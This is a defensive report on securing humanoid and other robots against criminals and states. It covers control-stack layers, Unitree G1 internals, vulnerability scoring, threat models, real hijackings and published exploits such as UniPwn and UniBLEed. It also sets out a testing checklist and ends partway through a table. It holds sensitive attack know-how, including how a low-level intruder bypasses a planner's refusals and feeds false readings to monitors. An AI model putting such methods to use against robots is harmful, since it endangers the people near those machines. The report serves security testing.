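# Securing robot control software against states and criminals

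## What software controls a robot and what an attacker could change

Most robots on sale contain several small computers that read sensors, exchange messages and drive motors. A growing number also include AI models that turn a spoken request into movement. Robots also connect to phones, office Wi-Fi and the maker's servers. Criminals and foreign states can attack all of these systems with the methods they already use on ordinary computers. The risks are different because a robot carries cameras and microphones around a building and may be heavy and strong enough to injure people.

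A robot's control stack is all the software between its task instructions and its motors: AI models, messaging, motion control and safety functions. Taking over part of the stack can let an attacker do up to four things, which are seeing, stopping, misdirecting and moving. Seeing means getting access to what the sensors record. Stopping ranges from freezing the robot to making it fall over. Misdirecting means giving the robot's software false information or the wrong task while that software still controls the movement. Moving means choosing the robot's movements directly. Which of these an attacker can do depends on the layer they take over, so it helps to follow one instruction down through the stack.

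### From "bring me the box" to the motors

Suppose a user says "bring me the box" to a humanoid robot. A planning model handles the sentence first. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a reasoning model that breaks a task into steps and tracks progress, and a vision-language-action model that carries out each step by turning camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The planner handles hundreds of decisions over several minutes, or roughly one a second.

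The action model outputs movement in short stretches. In *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts one of Google's models to humanoids, each stretch lasts 1.6 seconds, and the model computes the next only when the robot has finished the last. The output is coarse, consisting of target angles for the arms and hands and a walking speed and heading for the legs. *Language-Forcing* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gave a real humanoid almost the same instruction as the one above, "Carry the box". One pass through the model took 91 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and the robot succeeded in 22 of 30 trials. If a robot fails about a quarter of the time without any interference, its operator will have trouble telling sabotage from ordinary failure.

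A locomotion controller then turns the coarse targets into an angle for every joint while keeping the robot upright. *iGPC* (2026) ran such a controller at just over 50 updates a second on the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that many laboratories use. The robot's depth camera delivered 30 images a second, and its laser scanner delivered 10 scans a second.

At the bottom, motor drives turn angles into force. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the rule for the G1:

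torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

Kp sets how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target, and Kd sets how strongly it damps the motion. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) lists the maker's default knee settings as Kp = 300 and Kd = 6. Assuming the usual units, a stationary knee 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its target receives 60 newton-metres of torque. Two projects ran this control loop 200 and 500 times a second. The torque formula has no term for people, objects or the robot's instructions, and an attacker who can change the target or Kp can set how hard the joint pushes.

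Some makers now use neural networks for the whole control chain. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a slow reasoning layer, a layer that outputs joint targets 200 times a second, and a balance layer that runs 1,000 times a second. The balance layer replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code, which an auditor could read more easily than a network's weights.

Safety functions run at more than one point in the chain. According to Parada, Google's planner can detect a person nearby and call for a safe stop. Further down the chain, a safety filter changes movement commands that would bring the robot too close to a person or object.

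All these programs have to exchange data, often between separate computers. Many robots do this with ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System, version 2), an open-source framework. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a robot built this way as a graph in which each program is a node and data flows from sensor nodes through computing nodes to the nodes that drive the motors. A node publishes messages on a named topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. The camera program, for instance, publishes images without a list of the programs that will read them. The messages usually travel over DDS (the Data Distribution Service), a messaging standard that also lets programs on a network discover one another.

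That openness makes robots easy to build and extend, but it also helps intruders. Unless the builder has added authentication and encryption, an intruder can subscribe to the camera topic or publish on a command topic like any other program. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) reviewed 89 studies on the security of humanoids and related robots. About a third of them dealt with ROS and DDS, and the attacks they report include injecting unauthorised commands.

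### Inside the Unitree G1

The G1 is an example of a product with these layers. Mayoral-Vilches took one apart for Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security software firm, and published the teardown in September 2025. The report has an alarmed tone and recommends the kind of AI defence tool that the firm makes, so its conclusions need some care. Its inventory of parts is easier to trust because anyone with a G1 and administrative access can check it.

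The main computer is an eight-core Rockchip RK3588 with 8 gigabytes of memory, running Ubuntu Linux. The EDU+ version has a second computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, on which *FRoM-W1* (2026) ran its movement controller. For Unitree's larger H1, the same project ran its language-to-motion model on a workstation that exchanged data with the robot wirelessly. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* controlled a G1 from a laptop. In set-ups like these, the outside machine is part of the control stack, so an attacker who breaks into it also gains access to the robot.

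On the main computer, a program called master_service starts, stops and restarts the others. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) count 26 programs under it in *Cybersecurity AI*, a short companion to the teardown. Twenty-two start when the robot boots, beginning with networking and updates. Three are for testing, and one is permanently off. The busiest is ai_sport, the primary motion controller, which used about one and a half processor cores when the researchers measured it. A state estimator supports it by working out the robot's posture and speed. Other programs run the hands, speech, a chat service, Bluetooth, live video and updates. The robot's ROS 2 release, Foxy, lost support in May 2023.

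Because master_service restarts any program that dies, an unwanted program will come back after the owner kills it. An intruder who controlled master_service could use it to restart a malicious program whenever the owner killed it.

The robot's sensors include a depth and colour camera, a laser scanner, two microphones, a motion sensor and a satellite positioning receiver, and every joint reports its position and temperature. The robot sends this data over DDS, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the data was unencrypted on the robot's local network.

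Several connections lead out of the machine:

- Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link that many robots use for first-time setup, lets the owner's phone pass the Wi-Fi name and password to the robot. The teardown researchers found a serious flaw here.
- Wi-Fi puts the robot on the owner's network, along with whatever else is there.
- The phone app sends commands and receives live video through WebRTC, a common standard for video calls.
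- Unitree's cloud servers receive regular status reports and coordinate updates, and a separate connection serves the chat function.
- Updates replace the robot's programs over the internet.

An attacker must be within radio range to use Bluetooth, but can reach the cloud and the update service from anywhere. A break-in at either of those could lead to fleet compromise, which means control of many robots at once. Updates need particular scrutiny because they can rewrite the robot's software layers directly.

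### What each layer gives an attacker

The table sets the four gains against the layers. The rates come from the systems described above, and other robots will differ.

| Layer | How often it acts | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | About once a second or slower | Misdirecting: the robot fetches the wrong box or takes it to the wrong person. Often seeing as well, because the planner receives images and speech. |
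| Vision-language-action model | From once every 1.6 seconds to 200 times a second | Misdirecting, and moving within the limits of the controller below. Seeing through its camera input. |
| ROS 2 and DDS messages | As often as programs publish; 10 to 30 times a second for the G1's laser scanner and depth camera | Seeing by listening, misdirecting by false sensor data, moving by false commands, stopping by blocking messages. |
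| Locomotion controller | 50 to 1,000 times a second | Moving the whole body. Stopping, including a deliberate fall. |
| Safety functions | Depends on where they sit | Stopping through false alarms. Switching them off removes a limit on harmful movement. |
| Motor drives | 200 to 1,000 times a second | Moving or disabling single joints, whatever the layers above request. |
| Cloud and updates | When connected | Potentially all four, on many robots. |

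Stopping is often the mildest of the four for a wheeled cart, but it can be more serious for a legged robot, which has to balance all the time. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) puts the balance loops of four-legged machines at 100 to 1,000 updates a second and warns that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make one miss a step on the stairs and fall. It also lists delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for ordinary handheld control. These figures are consistent if the balance loop runs on the robot itself. A late command from the operator is then mostly a nuisance, while a late message inside the robot can make it fall, because a 50-millisecond delay means 25 missed updates in a loop that runs 500 times a second.

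The survey also calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres a second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. That calculation is simple physics, but the rest of the survey needs more caution because only 15 of its roughly 130 sources tested four-legged robots directly.

In some products, an attacker can control the motors without compromising most of the software stack. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (IOActive, 2026) describes tests that the security firm IOActive and Alias Robotics ran on three consumer robots. A powered exoskeleton accepted 177 unauthenticated Bluetooth commands, including motor control, from up to 70 metres away. The testers could also switch off a window-cleaning robot's suction motors in the middle of a job, which may make it fall from the glass.

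An attacker who controls a low layer of the software can bypass protections in the layers above it, because the upper layers act only through the lower ones. For example, the planner may refuse to swing the robot's arm at a person, but an attacker who controls the locomotion controller can replace the planner's commands with ones that do. Training the planner to behave better would not prevent this. Information also passes up through the lower layers, so the attacker can report normal joint angles to a monitor while the arm does something else.

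Root access, meaning full administrative control of a computer, gives an attacker this position on everything the computer runs. With root access to the machine that runs master_service, an intruder could replace the motion controller or edit the safety software. *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) describes such a case on Universal Robots' industrial arms. A flaw in a network service gave root access to the arm's controller, which an attacker could use to command the arm or disable its safety mechanisms completely. However, root access to one computer does not automatically give root access to another, and a stop circuit that no software can override would still work.

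Attacks on the upper layers still matter. These layers are usually easier to reach, since a planner has to accept speech and images from whoever is nearby, and an attacker who only wants the robot to carry a box out of the building may never need root access. Surve and colleagues divide a humanoid into seven layers, from its mechanics to its interactions with people. They find that known attacks cluster at the boundaries between layers and that few studies follow an attack across more than one layer. A tester who checks each layer alone will therefore miss the most important route, which runs from an easy entry point at the top or side to the motors at the bottom.

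Some flaws are wormable, meaning that one compromised robot can use them to compromise others without human help. Sabouri cites research on an exploit that could spread this way through a fleet over Bluetooth Low Energy.

### Scoring flaws in machines that can hurt people

Security teams track software flaws with two public systems. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each known flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and many organisations use the score to decide what to fix first.

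Version 3 of CVSS adds up two parts. Exploitability covers how close the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to help. Impact combines the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each with a weight of 0, 0.22 or 0.56:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Mayoral Vilches and colleagues calculate the severity of a flaw that let anyone on the network control small robots made by Robotis. They score it 3.9 for exploitability and 5.2 for impact, which gives a total of 9.1, rated as critical.

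That calculation doesn't include injury, so the same flaw would get the same 9.1 on a toy and on a machine that can break an arm. The weights are also based on the assumption that attackers rarely have physical access to the computer, which is true for a server in a locked room but not for a robot in an airport.

Defenders of CVSS can cite FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from the association of security teams that maintains the standard. Since version 3.0, it has let analysts count damage beyond the vulnerable system, which can include harm to people. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues had already tried that option on a car accessory whose flaw could let an attacker crash the car. It raised the score from 7.6 to 8.8, which looks like a small increase for possible deaths.

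The proposed Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) extends the CVSS formula. A safety term raises the impact score by about 1.2 points if the flaw endangers the robot's surroundings and by 2.7 if it endangers people. An age factor raises the score of flaws that makers have left unfixed for years. RVSS also distinguishes a robot's internal network from outside networks, and robots in public places from robots behind a fence.

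The paper compares the two scoring systems on four cases. The Robotis flaw's score fell from 9.1 to 7.7, mainly because the attacker had to be nearby. The score for a flaw in a telepresence robot rose from 8.8 to 10, and the Universal Robots flaw stayed at 10. A fault in ROS 2 messaging rose from 0 to 5.9, but the higher score depends on the paper's assumption that an attacker could use the fault to take control.

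RVSS addresses the right question, but its results are not very convincing. The telepresence robot is slow, and the RVSS paper describes it as posing little danger, yet it gets the same score as an industrial arm whose safety mechanisms an attacker can switch off. Because the scale stops at 10, it cannot rank the worst cases above others that already reach the maximum. The specification is also inconsistent in places. For flaws between one and three years old, the text gives an age factor of 1.2 and the table gives 1.3. RVSS has not replaced CVSS. IOActive, which helped develop RVSS, still quoted a CVSS score of 10.0 in 2026 for a robot lawnmower that gave root access to anyone who connected.

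The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) reported criticism that CVSS 3.1 represented human safety poorly. Version 4.0 added a Safety metric, but it belongs to a supplemental group that, according to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, does not affect the final score. The same group contains "Automatable", which SecurityWeek explains as meaning wormable. Two of the things a fleet owner most needs to know about a flaw, whether it can hurt someone and whether it can spread, may therefore not affect its score.

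Safety can change a flaw's CVSS score through the environmental metrics, which an organisation fills in for its own equipment. SecurityWeek notes that version 4.0 added safety values to these metrics. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues found in 2018 that published flaw reports seldom include environmental metrics, so a robot's owner should rescore each serious flaw for that robot and the place where it works.

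The supplemental metric is a crude guide for that job. *Safety*, a page from CERT/CC, the US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists the metric's values as "Present" and "Negligible", so a "marginal" accident gets the same value as a "catastrophic" one. CERT/CC's separate *Safety Impact* scale grades the severity of the harm and reserves its top level for outcomes such as multiple deaths. It suits robots better because it distinguishes a flaw that strands a delivery cart from one that lets an attacker move an industrial arm.

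## Deciding who would attack a robot, and why

A severity score doesn't measure whether anyone would bother to use the flaw. An owner with fifty open flaws and the budget to fix ten has to judge that separately, usually by writing a threat model, which is a list of the attacks worth worrying about. Each line names an attacker, their access, their goal and the consequence for the owner. For a household robot, one line might read: "A burglar who has bought a leaked password logs in to the owner's account, watches through the camera to learn when the house is empty, and steals the jewellery."

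Unlike a vague line such as "Hackers take over the robot", a line that specific shows the owner where to intervene. Changing the password removes the attacker's access, and covering the camera defeats the attacker's goal.

Access deserves the most thought because it determines how many people could carry out the attack. Few attackers seem to need physical access to the robot. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), attackers could use 897 of the 1,134 flaws assessed over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required someone to touch the hardware. The gap may partly reflect where researchers look, since testing a network service is cheaper than dismantling a robot.

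A threat model that starts with a break-in leaves out attackers who already have access, such as the maker or a dismissed technician whose login still works. A government that can give the maker orders may have access too.

### What criminals and states want

Criminals mostly want money. They can stop a factory's robots and charge for restarting them, or use a home robot to film people and blackmail them. They can also steal goods, or use a robot's computer to attack other computers on the same network. States want secrets, and some also want the means to do damage later. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) is a notice from the US communications regulator that also covers robots. It quotes the government's official view that hostile actors could use data from foreign-made robots to watch Americans, to help foreign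 intelligence services or to "remotely commandeer the robots".

| Goal | Usual attacker | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion by stopping production | Criminals | The power to disable robots, without steering them |
| Spying in homes | Criminals | Data only: camera, microphone or floor map |
| Theft of goods or of the robot | Criminals | Control of movement, or of the task the robot is given |
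| A base for attacking other computers | Both | The ability to run programs on the robot |
| Espionage | States | Data only |
| Access kept for a later crisis | States | A login or hidden program that survives updates; control of movement only if the crisis comes |
| Sabotage | States | The power to stop robots, or control of movement |

An attacker can achieve most of these goals without moving the robot. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors protects people from a hijacked robot's movements, but it doesn't stop the camera from recording or the computer from probing the office network.

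Buyers can easily overlook the risk that an attacker will use a robot as a base for attacking other systems, because the robot itself keeps working normally. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026), a Spanish newspaper report on the Unitree G1 teardown, gives this risk as much space as spying. The teardown researchers described an AI agent that would run on the robot, scout the surrounding network and then attack it. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) rates fraud committed this way as a high risk to businesses, level with halted production and stolen designs. The company sells threat intelligence, and its ratings are judgements that are not based on incident counts.

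The same firm describes a scenario of state espionage. A munitions maker buys 100 humanoids from abroad at about half the price of an American model, and the robots start sending images, sound and maps to servers in the country of manufacture. Operatives within Bluetooth range later order one robot into a restricted area, and the command spreads to every robot within ten metres. The company then takes all 100 out of service, and production stops for weeks.

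The story is useful because much of the damage comes from the company's own response, which a threat model should include under consequences. But its opening may go further than the evidence. The G1 teardown found that the robot sent reports to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. Recorded Future states without qualification in its summary that robots send audio and video to China, but later writes that the G1's data "potentially" included them.

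### What has happened to real robots

The best-known misuse of robots fits neither group in the table very well. In 2024, strangers took over several Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in American homes. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard something like a broken-up voice from his. According to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024), he opened the app and saw that someone outside his household was using the live camera and the remote control. He thought it was a glitch and rebooted the vacuum.

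On the day Swenson moved his robot to the garage, another X2 chased a dog around a Los Angeles home while hackers shouted abuse through its speaker. Five days later, one in El Paso shouted racial slurs until its owners unplugged it. It is unclear how many other robots the hackers reached, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. Neither account mentions a demand for money, and the aim seems to have been harassment for its own sake. A threat model for a consumer robot therefore needs to include attackers who enjoy harassing others.

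Ecovacs blamed the hack on credential stuffing (trying passwords leaked from other websites), according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). If the company was right, the attackers needed no flaw in the robot's software, because a customer's ordinary login gave them access to the camera and steering.

In autumn 2025 hackers broke into the servers of Promobot, a Russian maker of service robots, and cut the company off from its design documents and business systems. Promobot strengthened its defences, but about two weeks later the hackers got in again, and the chairman, Alexei Yuzhakov, could not say how. CNews' *Хакеры дважды парализовали работу крупного российского производителя роботов* (2025) reports that backups prevented critical damage. There is no sign that the hackers reached customers' robots, but a fleet owner should still add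 the maker's office network to the threat model, because an intruder there may be able to reach the systems that build and send out updates.

Headlines can make the record of attacks on robots look longer than it is. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* has a headline about malware targeting industrial robots, but the article describes a flaw in Universal Robots' software with a CVSS score of 9.8 and reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no attack that used it.

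### What researchers have demonstrated

Demonstrated attacks go much further than the real cases. The modern series of demonstrations begins with *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, a study by Cerrudo and Apa (2017) for IOActive. They examined technology from six makers, including SoftBank, UBTECH and Universal Robots, and found nearly 50 flaws without attempting a full audit. Because robots were expensive, they worked mainly on the apps, operating systems and firmware. Most of the robots communicated insecurely, and some important services required no password. Most also failed to check properly who was allowed to install software.

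Cerrudo and Apa attribute the problem partly to the habit of turning research prototypes into products without adding the protection that the prototypes never needed. To show the potential harm, they cite accidents such as one in Alabama in 2015, when an industrial robot suddenly restarted and killed a worker. They do not establish whether an attacker could have triggered the restart.

The makers did little with the findings. IOActive said in 2026 that four of the six makers had replied. Two promised fixes but never delivered them, and one flaw took more than a year to patch.

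In 2018 IOActive built ransomware for NAO and Pepper, two SoftBank humanoids. Ordinary ransomware encrypts a company's files, but a robot passes most of its data on and stores little that its owner would pay to recover, so the researchers disabled the software that made the robot work. They also disrupted the factory reset so that the owner could not wipe the machine. Digital Trends' *Hackers could seize robots with ransomware, costing companies millions* reported that about 10,000 NAOs and 20,000 Peppers were in use, and quoted the researchers' warning that an owner might wait weeks for a repair. The victim might pay the ransom to avoid shipping the robot back to the factory.

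A year later, *Industrial robot ransomware* (Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to factory equipment. It presented Akerbeltz, ransomware that locks robot arms made by Universal Robots. The paper describes an attack that starts with a break-in, spreads to other machines and ends with control of the arm. According to *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), the attack made the UR3 arm useless and caused the loss of the intellectual property stored in it. An owner with copies of the arm's programs stored elsewhere would lose much less. The team worked for Alias Robotics, the firm behind the G1 teardown, and said it wanted to raise awareness.

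The most alarming demonstrations come from China. Qu Shipei, of the security firm Darknavy, took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist in about a minute. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* reports that the light on the robot's head turned red, it stopped obeying its controller, and it rushed at the journalist swinging its fist. The minute presumably excludes the time Darknavy spent finding the flaws. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* describes how researchers at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, hijacked robots by voice command or wireless link and had them pass the attack to others. Recorded Future adds that the attack also spread to robots nobody was using, which makes it wormable, at least in a competition setting.

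An attacker can also control a robot from another continent. In May 2026 Andreas Makris, who had worked on the G1 research, remotely steered Yarbo robot lawnmowers in the United States while he was in Germany. He nearly ran over an editor of The Verge, according to the OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026).

### The precedent for sabotage by states

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a civilian robot, so the precedents come from other machinery. The standard example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It attacked the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, changing their speed until many of them failed while showing the operators recorded readings from normal operation. It could spread on USB sticks, so keeping the control computers off the internet did not protect them. Experts widely attribute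 Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

Like Stuxnet, an attack on a robot could combine harmful commands with reassuring readings, since an intruder in the lower layers of the control stack can falsify what the upper layers receive. But Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of one plant and, by most accounts, years of work. For a long time it was reasonable to think that only a rich state with a very important target would make that effort.

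Events in 2026 weaken that argument. In May, hackers got into the freezer controllers of a large Israeli food plant. They changed the safety limits, switched off the alerts and ran the compressors until they burned out, then destroyed the evidence. Production stopped for more than a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad, according to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026). Omri Segev Moyal, whose firm handled the incident, is confident that the attackers were Iranian military hackers, partly because they claimed the attack.

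Moyal also thinks AI helped the intruders, because they tried settings faster than a person could. A simple script can do that too, so the speed alone doesn't show that they used AI. It matters more to robot owners that the attackers apparently learned to wreck the machine by experimenting on it, whereas Stuxnet's builders had to know their target in advance.

The freezer attacks then spread. In October a cyberattack knocked out refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets, according to Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets*. Investigators have not identified the attackers. The stores belonged to rival chains but used management software from one supplier, Danfoss, which said that most of the affected systems were too old to receive updates. Many robot owners could likewise come to depend on one maker and on machines that outlast their software support.

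### Does the quiet mean the risk is low?

In August 2025 Surve and colleagues wrote that there had been no major, publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids. That still appears to be true in early December 2026. Recorded Future would have had good reason to describe such an attack, but in May it only forecast one within the next decade and pointed to the Ecovacs vacuums as an early sign. Modern Robotics' survey of robot security news on 4 December lists several new flaws and no confirmed attacks. This is weak evidence, because news coverage can miss attacks.

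One reading is that the risk is low because criminals have better options. They can already stop a company by encrypting its office computers, and they know how to do it. CNews cites a count of more than 450 ransomware attacks on Russian companies in 2025. The history of robot ransomware supports this reading. IOActive showed the method in 2018, when about 30,000 suitable robots were in use, and no criminal group is known to have copied it.

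The other explanation is that there have been too few robots to attract criminals, and that owners would miss many attacks anyway. According to heise online's *39C3*, the Darknavy researchers say that Unitree has sold more than 50,000 G1s, though Unitree is not the source of that number. Even if it is right, household robots are far more common. Modern Robotics reports that a researcher watching one cloud region for a day saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers of Shark vacuums. Strangers have hijacked robot vacuums, which are common, but apparently not humanoids.

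Detection is clearly poor. Swenson looked in the app because his vacuum was making noises, and he still thought the vacuum was faulty. Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026) reports that a software engineer stumbled on live video from 7,000 homes while rewiring his own DJI vacuum. There is little reason to think those households would have noticed. Even large organisations struggle to identify attacks. Refrigeration failed at US military grocery stores in August 2026, and months later the Pentagon had still not said officially whether it blamed hackers.

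The lack of publicly reported attacks is fair evidence that extortion and attacks that make a robot hurt someone have been rare. An extortionist has to contact the victim, and a humanoid that hits someone on command would make the news, so if such attacks were common, some would have become public. The lack of reports is almost no evidence about whether spies have broken in, or states that want access they can use in a crisis, because both try to leave no trace.

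Attacks on robots have been rare so far, but they may not be next year. KJZZ traces the freezer attacks to March 2026, seven months before the French supermarkets lost their refrigeration. Robots are becoming more common, and IOActive argues that AI tools have removed the need for specialist skill that once kept attackers away.

### Ranking three attacks on a warehouse

Suppose a company runs a warehouse with 200 mobile robots, all managed from one server, and wants to rank three attacks. There are no good public figures for how often any of them happens, so every number below is an assumption.

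- **Extortion.** A criminal gang gets into the server through a stolen staff password and disables all 200 robots. The company refuses to pay and needs ten days to recover. Each day costs $100,000 in lost profit and extra labour, and restoring each robot costs $1,000, for a total of $1.2 million. The yearly chance is 2%.
- **Spying.** An intruder takes over one robot and copies its images and maps to learn what the warehouse stores and for whom. Investigating the leak and losing a customer cost $150,000. The yearly chance is 10%, because one poorly protected robot is enough.
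- **Injury.** An attacker within radio range takes control of a robot and drives it into a worker. Compensation, legal costs and a shutdown come to $5 million. The yearly chance is 0.1%, because few attackers gain anything from hurting a stranger.

Multiplying chance by cost gives the expected loss per year:

| Attack | Yearly chance | Cost if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
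| Extortion | 2% | $1,200,000 | $24,000 |
| Spying | 10% | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Injury | 0.1% | $5,000,000 | $5,000 |

Spying is the most likely attack and injury the most expensive, but extortion has the highest expected loss. That result depends heavily on the assumption that one break-in reaches the whole fleet. Suppose the company splits the robots into groups with separate servers and passwords, and the cost of extortion falls in proportion to the number of robots stopped. If the gang can stop fewer than 125 robots, spying has the highest expected loss. If it can stop fewer than 42, extortion has the lowest, below injury. Splitting the fleet protects much less against spying and injury, because a spy or a violent attacker needs only one robot.

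The ranking also depends on recovery time. If an attacker disables all 200 robots, extortion ranks below spying when the company can recover in less than five and a half days. The company can measure its recovery time in a rehearsal, and it can check in an afternoon how many robots one password controls.

The yearly chances are much harder to check, and the order at the top is sensitive to them. Cutting the chance of extortion from 2% to just under 1.25% would also put spying first. Injury is more firmly in third place, since its chance would have to triple for its average yearly cost to match that of spying. The company still should not ignore injury, because an average of $5,000 a year does not convey the severity of a crushed leg. Most employers would want to set a limit on that risk before comparing costs.

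## Testing the robot's short-range radio and local network

In the warehouse example, a spy needs only one poorly protected robot. An owner can find out how well a robot is protected by paying someone to attack it. The natural place to start is Bluetooth and the local network, because anyone in or near the building can reach them.

The tester needs the owner's written permission, which covers the robot and the owner's network but not the maker's servers. A legged robot should hang from a frame during the tests, because crashing one program can make it fall. The tester should record the firmware version (the release of the robot's built-in software), since any update can change the results. A second robot of the same model is worth borrowing, because trying one robot's key on the other is the most direct way to learn whether they share a key.

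Alias Robotics publishes the Robot Security Framework, a method for assessing a whole robot. The four checks below cover only the radio and the local network, and are ordered from the outside inwards.

| Check | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Setup radio | After setup, the robot ignores Bluetooth requests until someone presses a button on its body. Each robot has its own key. Malformed Wi-Fi details produce an error and nothing else. | An unpaired phone gets more than the robot's name. One robot's key works on another. Malformed details crash or restart a program. |
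| Local Wi-Fi | A laptop on the same network finds only the services that the maker documents, and each one requires a login. | Any service shows data or accepts a command without a login. |
| App sessions | A second phone cannot join without the operator's consent. The operator can see who is connected and remove them. A former owner's phone stops working after a reset. | Two phones control the robot and the operator gets no warning, or one phone locks the operator out. |
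| Internal messages | A program that the tester adds to the network can't read the robot's messages, and the robot ignores what it sends. | The program can read camera images, or a harmless test message changes something on the robot. |

A crash counts as a failure even if the tester can't exploit it further. Some memory errors that give an attacker root access first show up as crashes, and an attacker may have more time than the tester to exploit them.

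### The setup radio: two attacks on Unitree robots

When an owner sets up a robot over Bluetooth Low Energy, the phone that sends the Wi-Fi details is new to the robot, so the robot needs a way to distinguish the owner's phone from a stranger's. Researchers have twice shown that Unitree's method for doing this failed.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the first attack, UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, it gave root access to the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and to the G1 and H1 humanoids. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) sums up the causes:

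- **A shared key.** The robots encrypted their Bluetooth traffic with a key built into the software, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could send valid messages to the others.
- **Weak authentication.** To accept a phone, the robot only checked for one fixed word.
- **Unchecked input.** The robot inserted the Wi-Fi details into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could disguise a command as Wi-Fi details.

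The third mistake did the most damage. Better keys would have let fewer people send Wi-Fi details, but checking those details would have stopped anyone from gaining root access this way. The same mistake affected four products because, according to the vulnerability database GCVE, Unitree's models all use firmware derived from one codebase, MIT Cheetah.

Unitree handled the report badly. The researchers began trying to reach the company in spring 2025 through LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses. According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, the flaws were still unfixed when the researchers published. At the end of September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In November, it opened an official flaw-reporting programme.

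Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, published the second attack, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme had spent about three months on the G1. The robots he attacked, the G1 EDU version, no longer shared one key. Each had its own key and gave nearby phones only an encrypted copy that Unitree's cloud service alone could decrypt.

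This was a better design, but the cloud service decrypted the key for any logged-in customer. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the service did not check whether the customer owned the robot, so a stranger with an ordinary account could obtain the key to someone else's machine. The rest of the attack again went through the code that handles Wi-Fi settings. That code still failed to check some of its input and also contained a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for and overwrites adjacent memory.

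Unitree replaced the key after UniPwn, but the Wi-Fi code it protected was still unsafe, so a tester who rechecked only the reported flaw would have passed the robot. After a fix, the tester should repeat the whole setup-radio check, including the parts an attacker could reach only with a valid key.

Laflamme also found a flaw that does not need Bluetooth. According to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, anyone on the robot's local network could gain root access by combining three weaknesses. The robot passed messages from the network to DDS without authentication, stored a key where any of its programs could read it, and accepted file uploads that could be saved outside their proper folder. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that the G1 is also a Wi-Fi router, so the local network may be the robot's own. A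 firewall around the office network would not stop an attacker who connected directly to the robot's Wi-Fi.

Both routes lead to the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker. Laflamme warns that an intruder there could spy on people, replace the robot's AI models or switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms.

Unitree responded much better this time. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid him $5,000 for the two attacks. Fixing the robots themselves took longer. On 2 September, Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not said whether public firmware contained them. By December, Modern Robotics had reported that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it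 reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked.

| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
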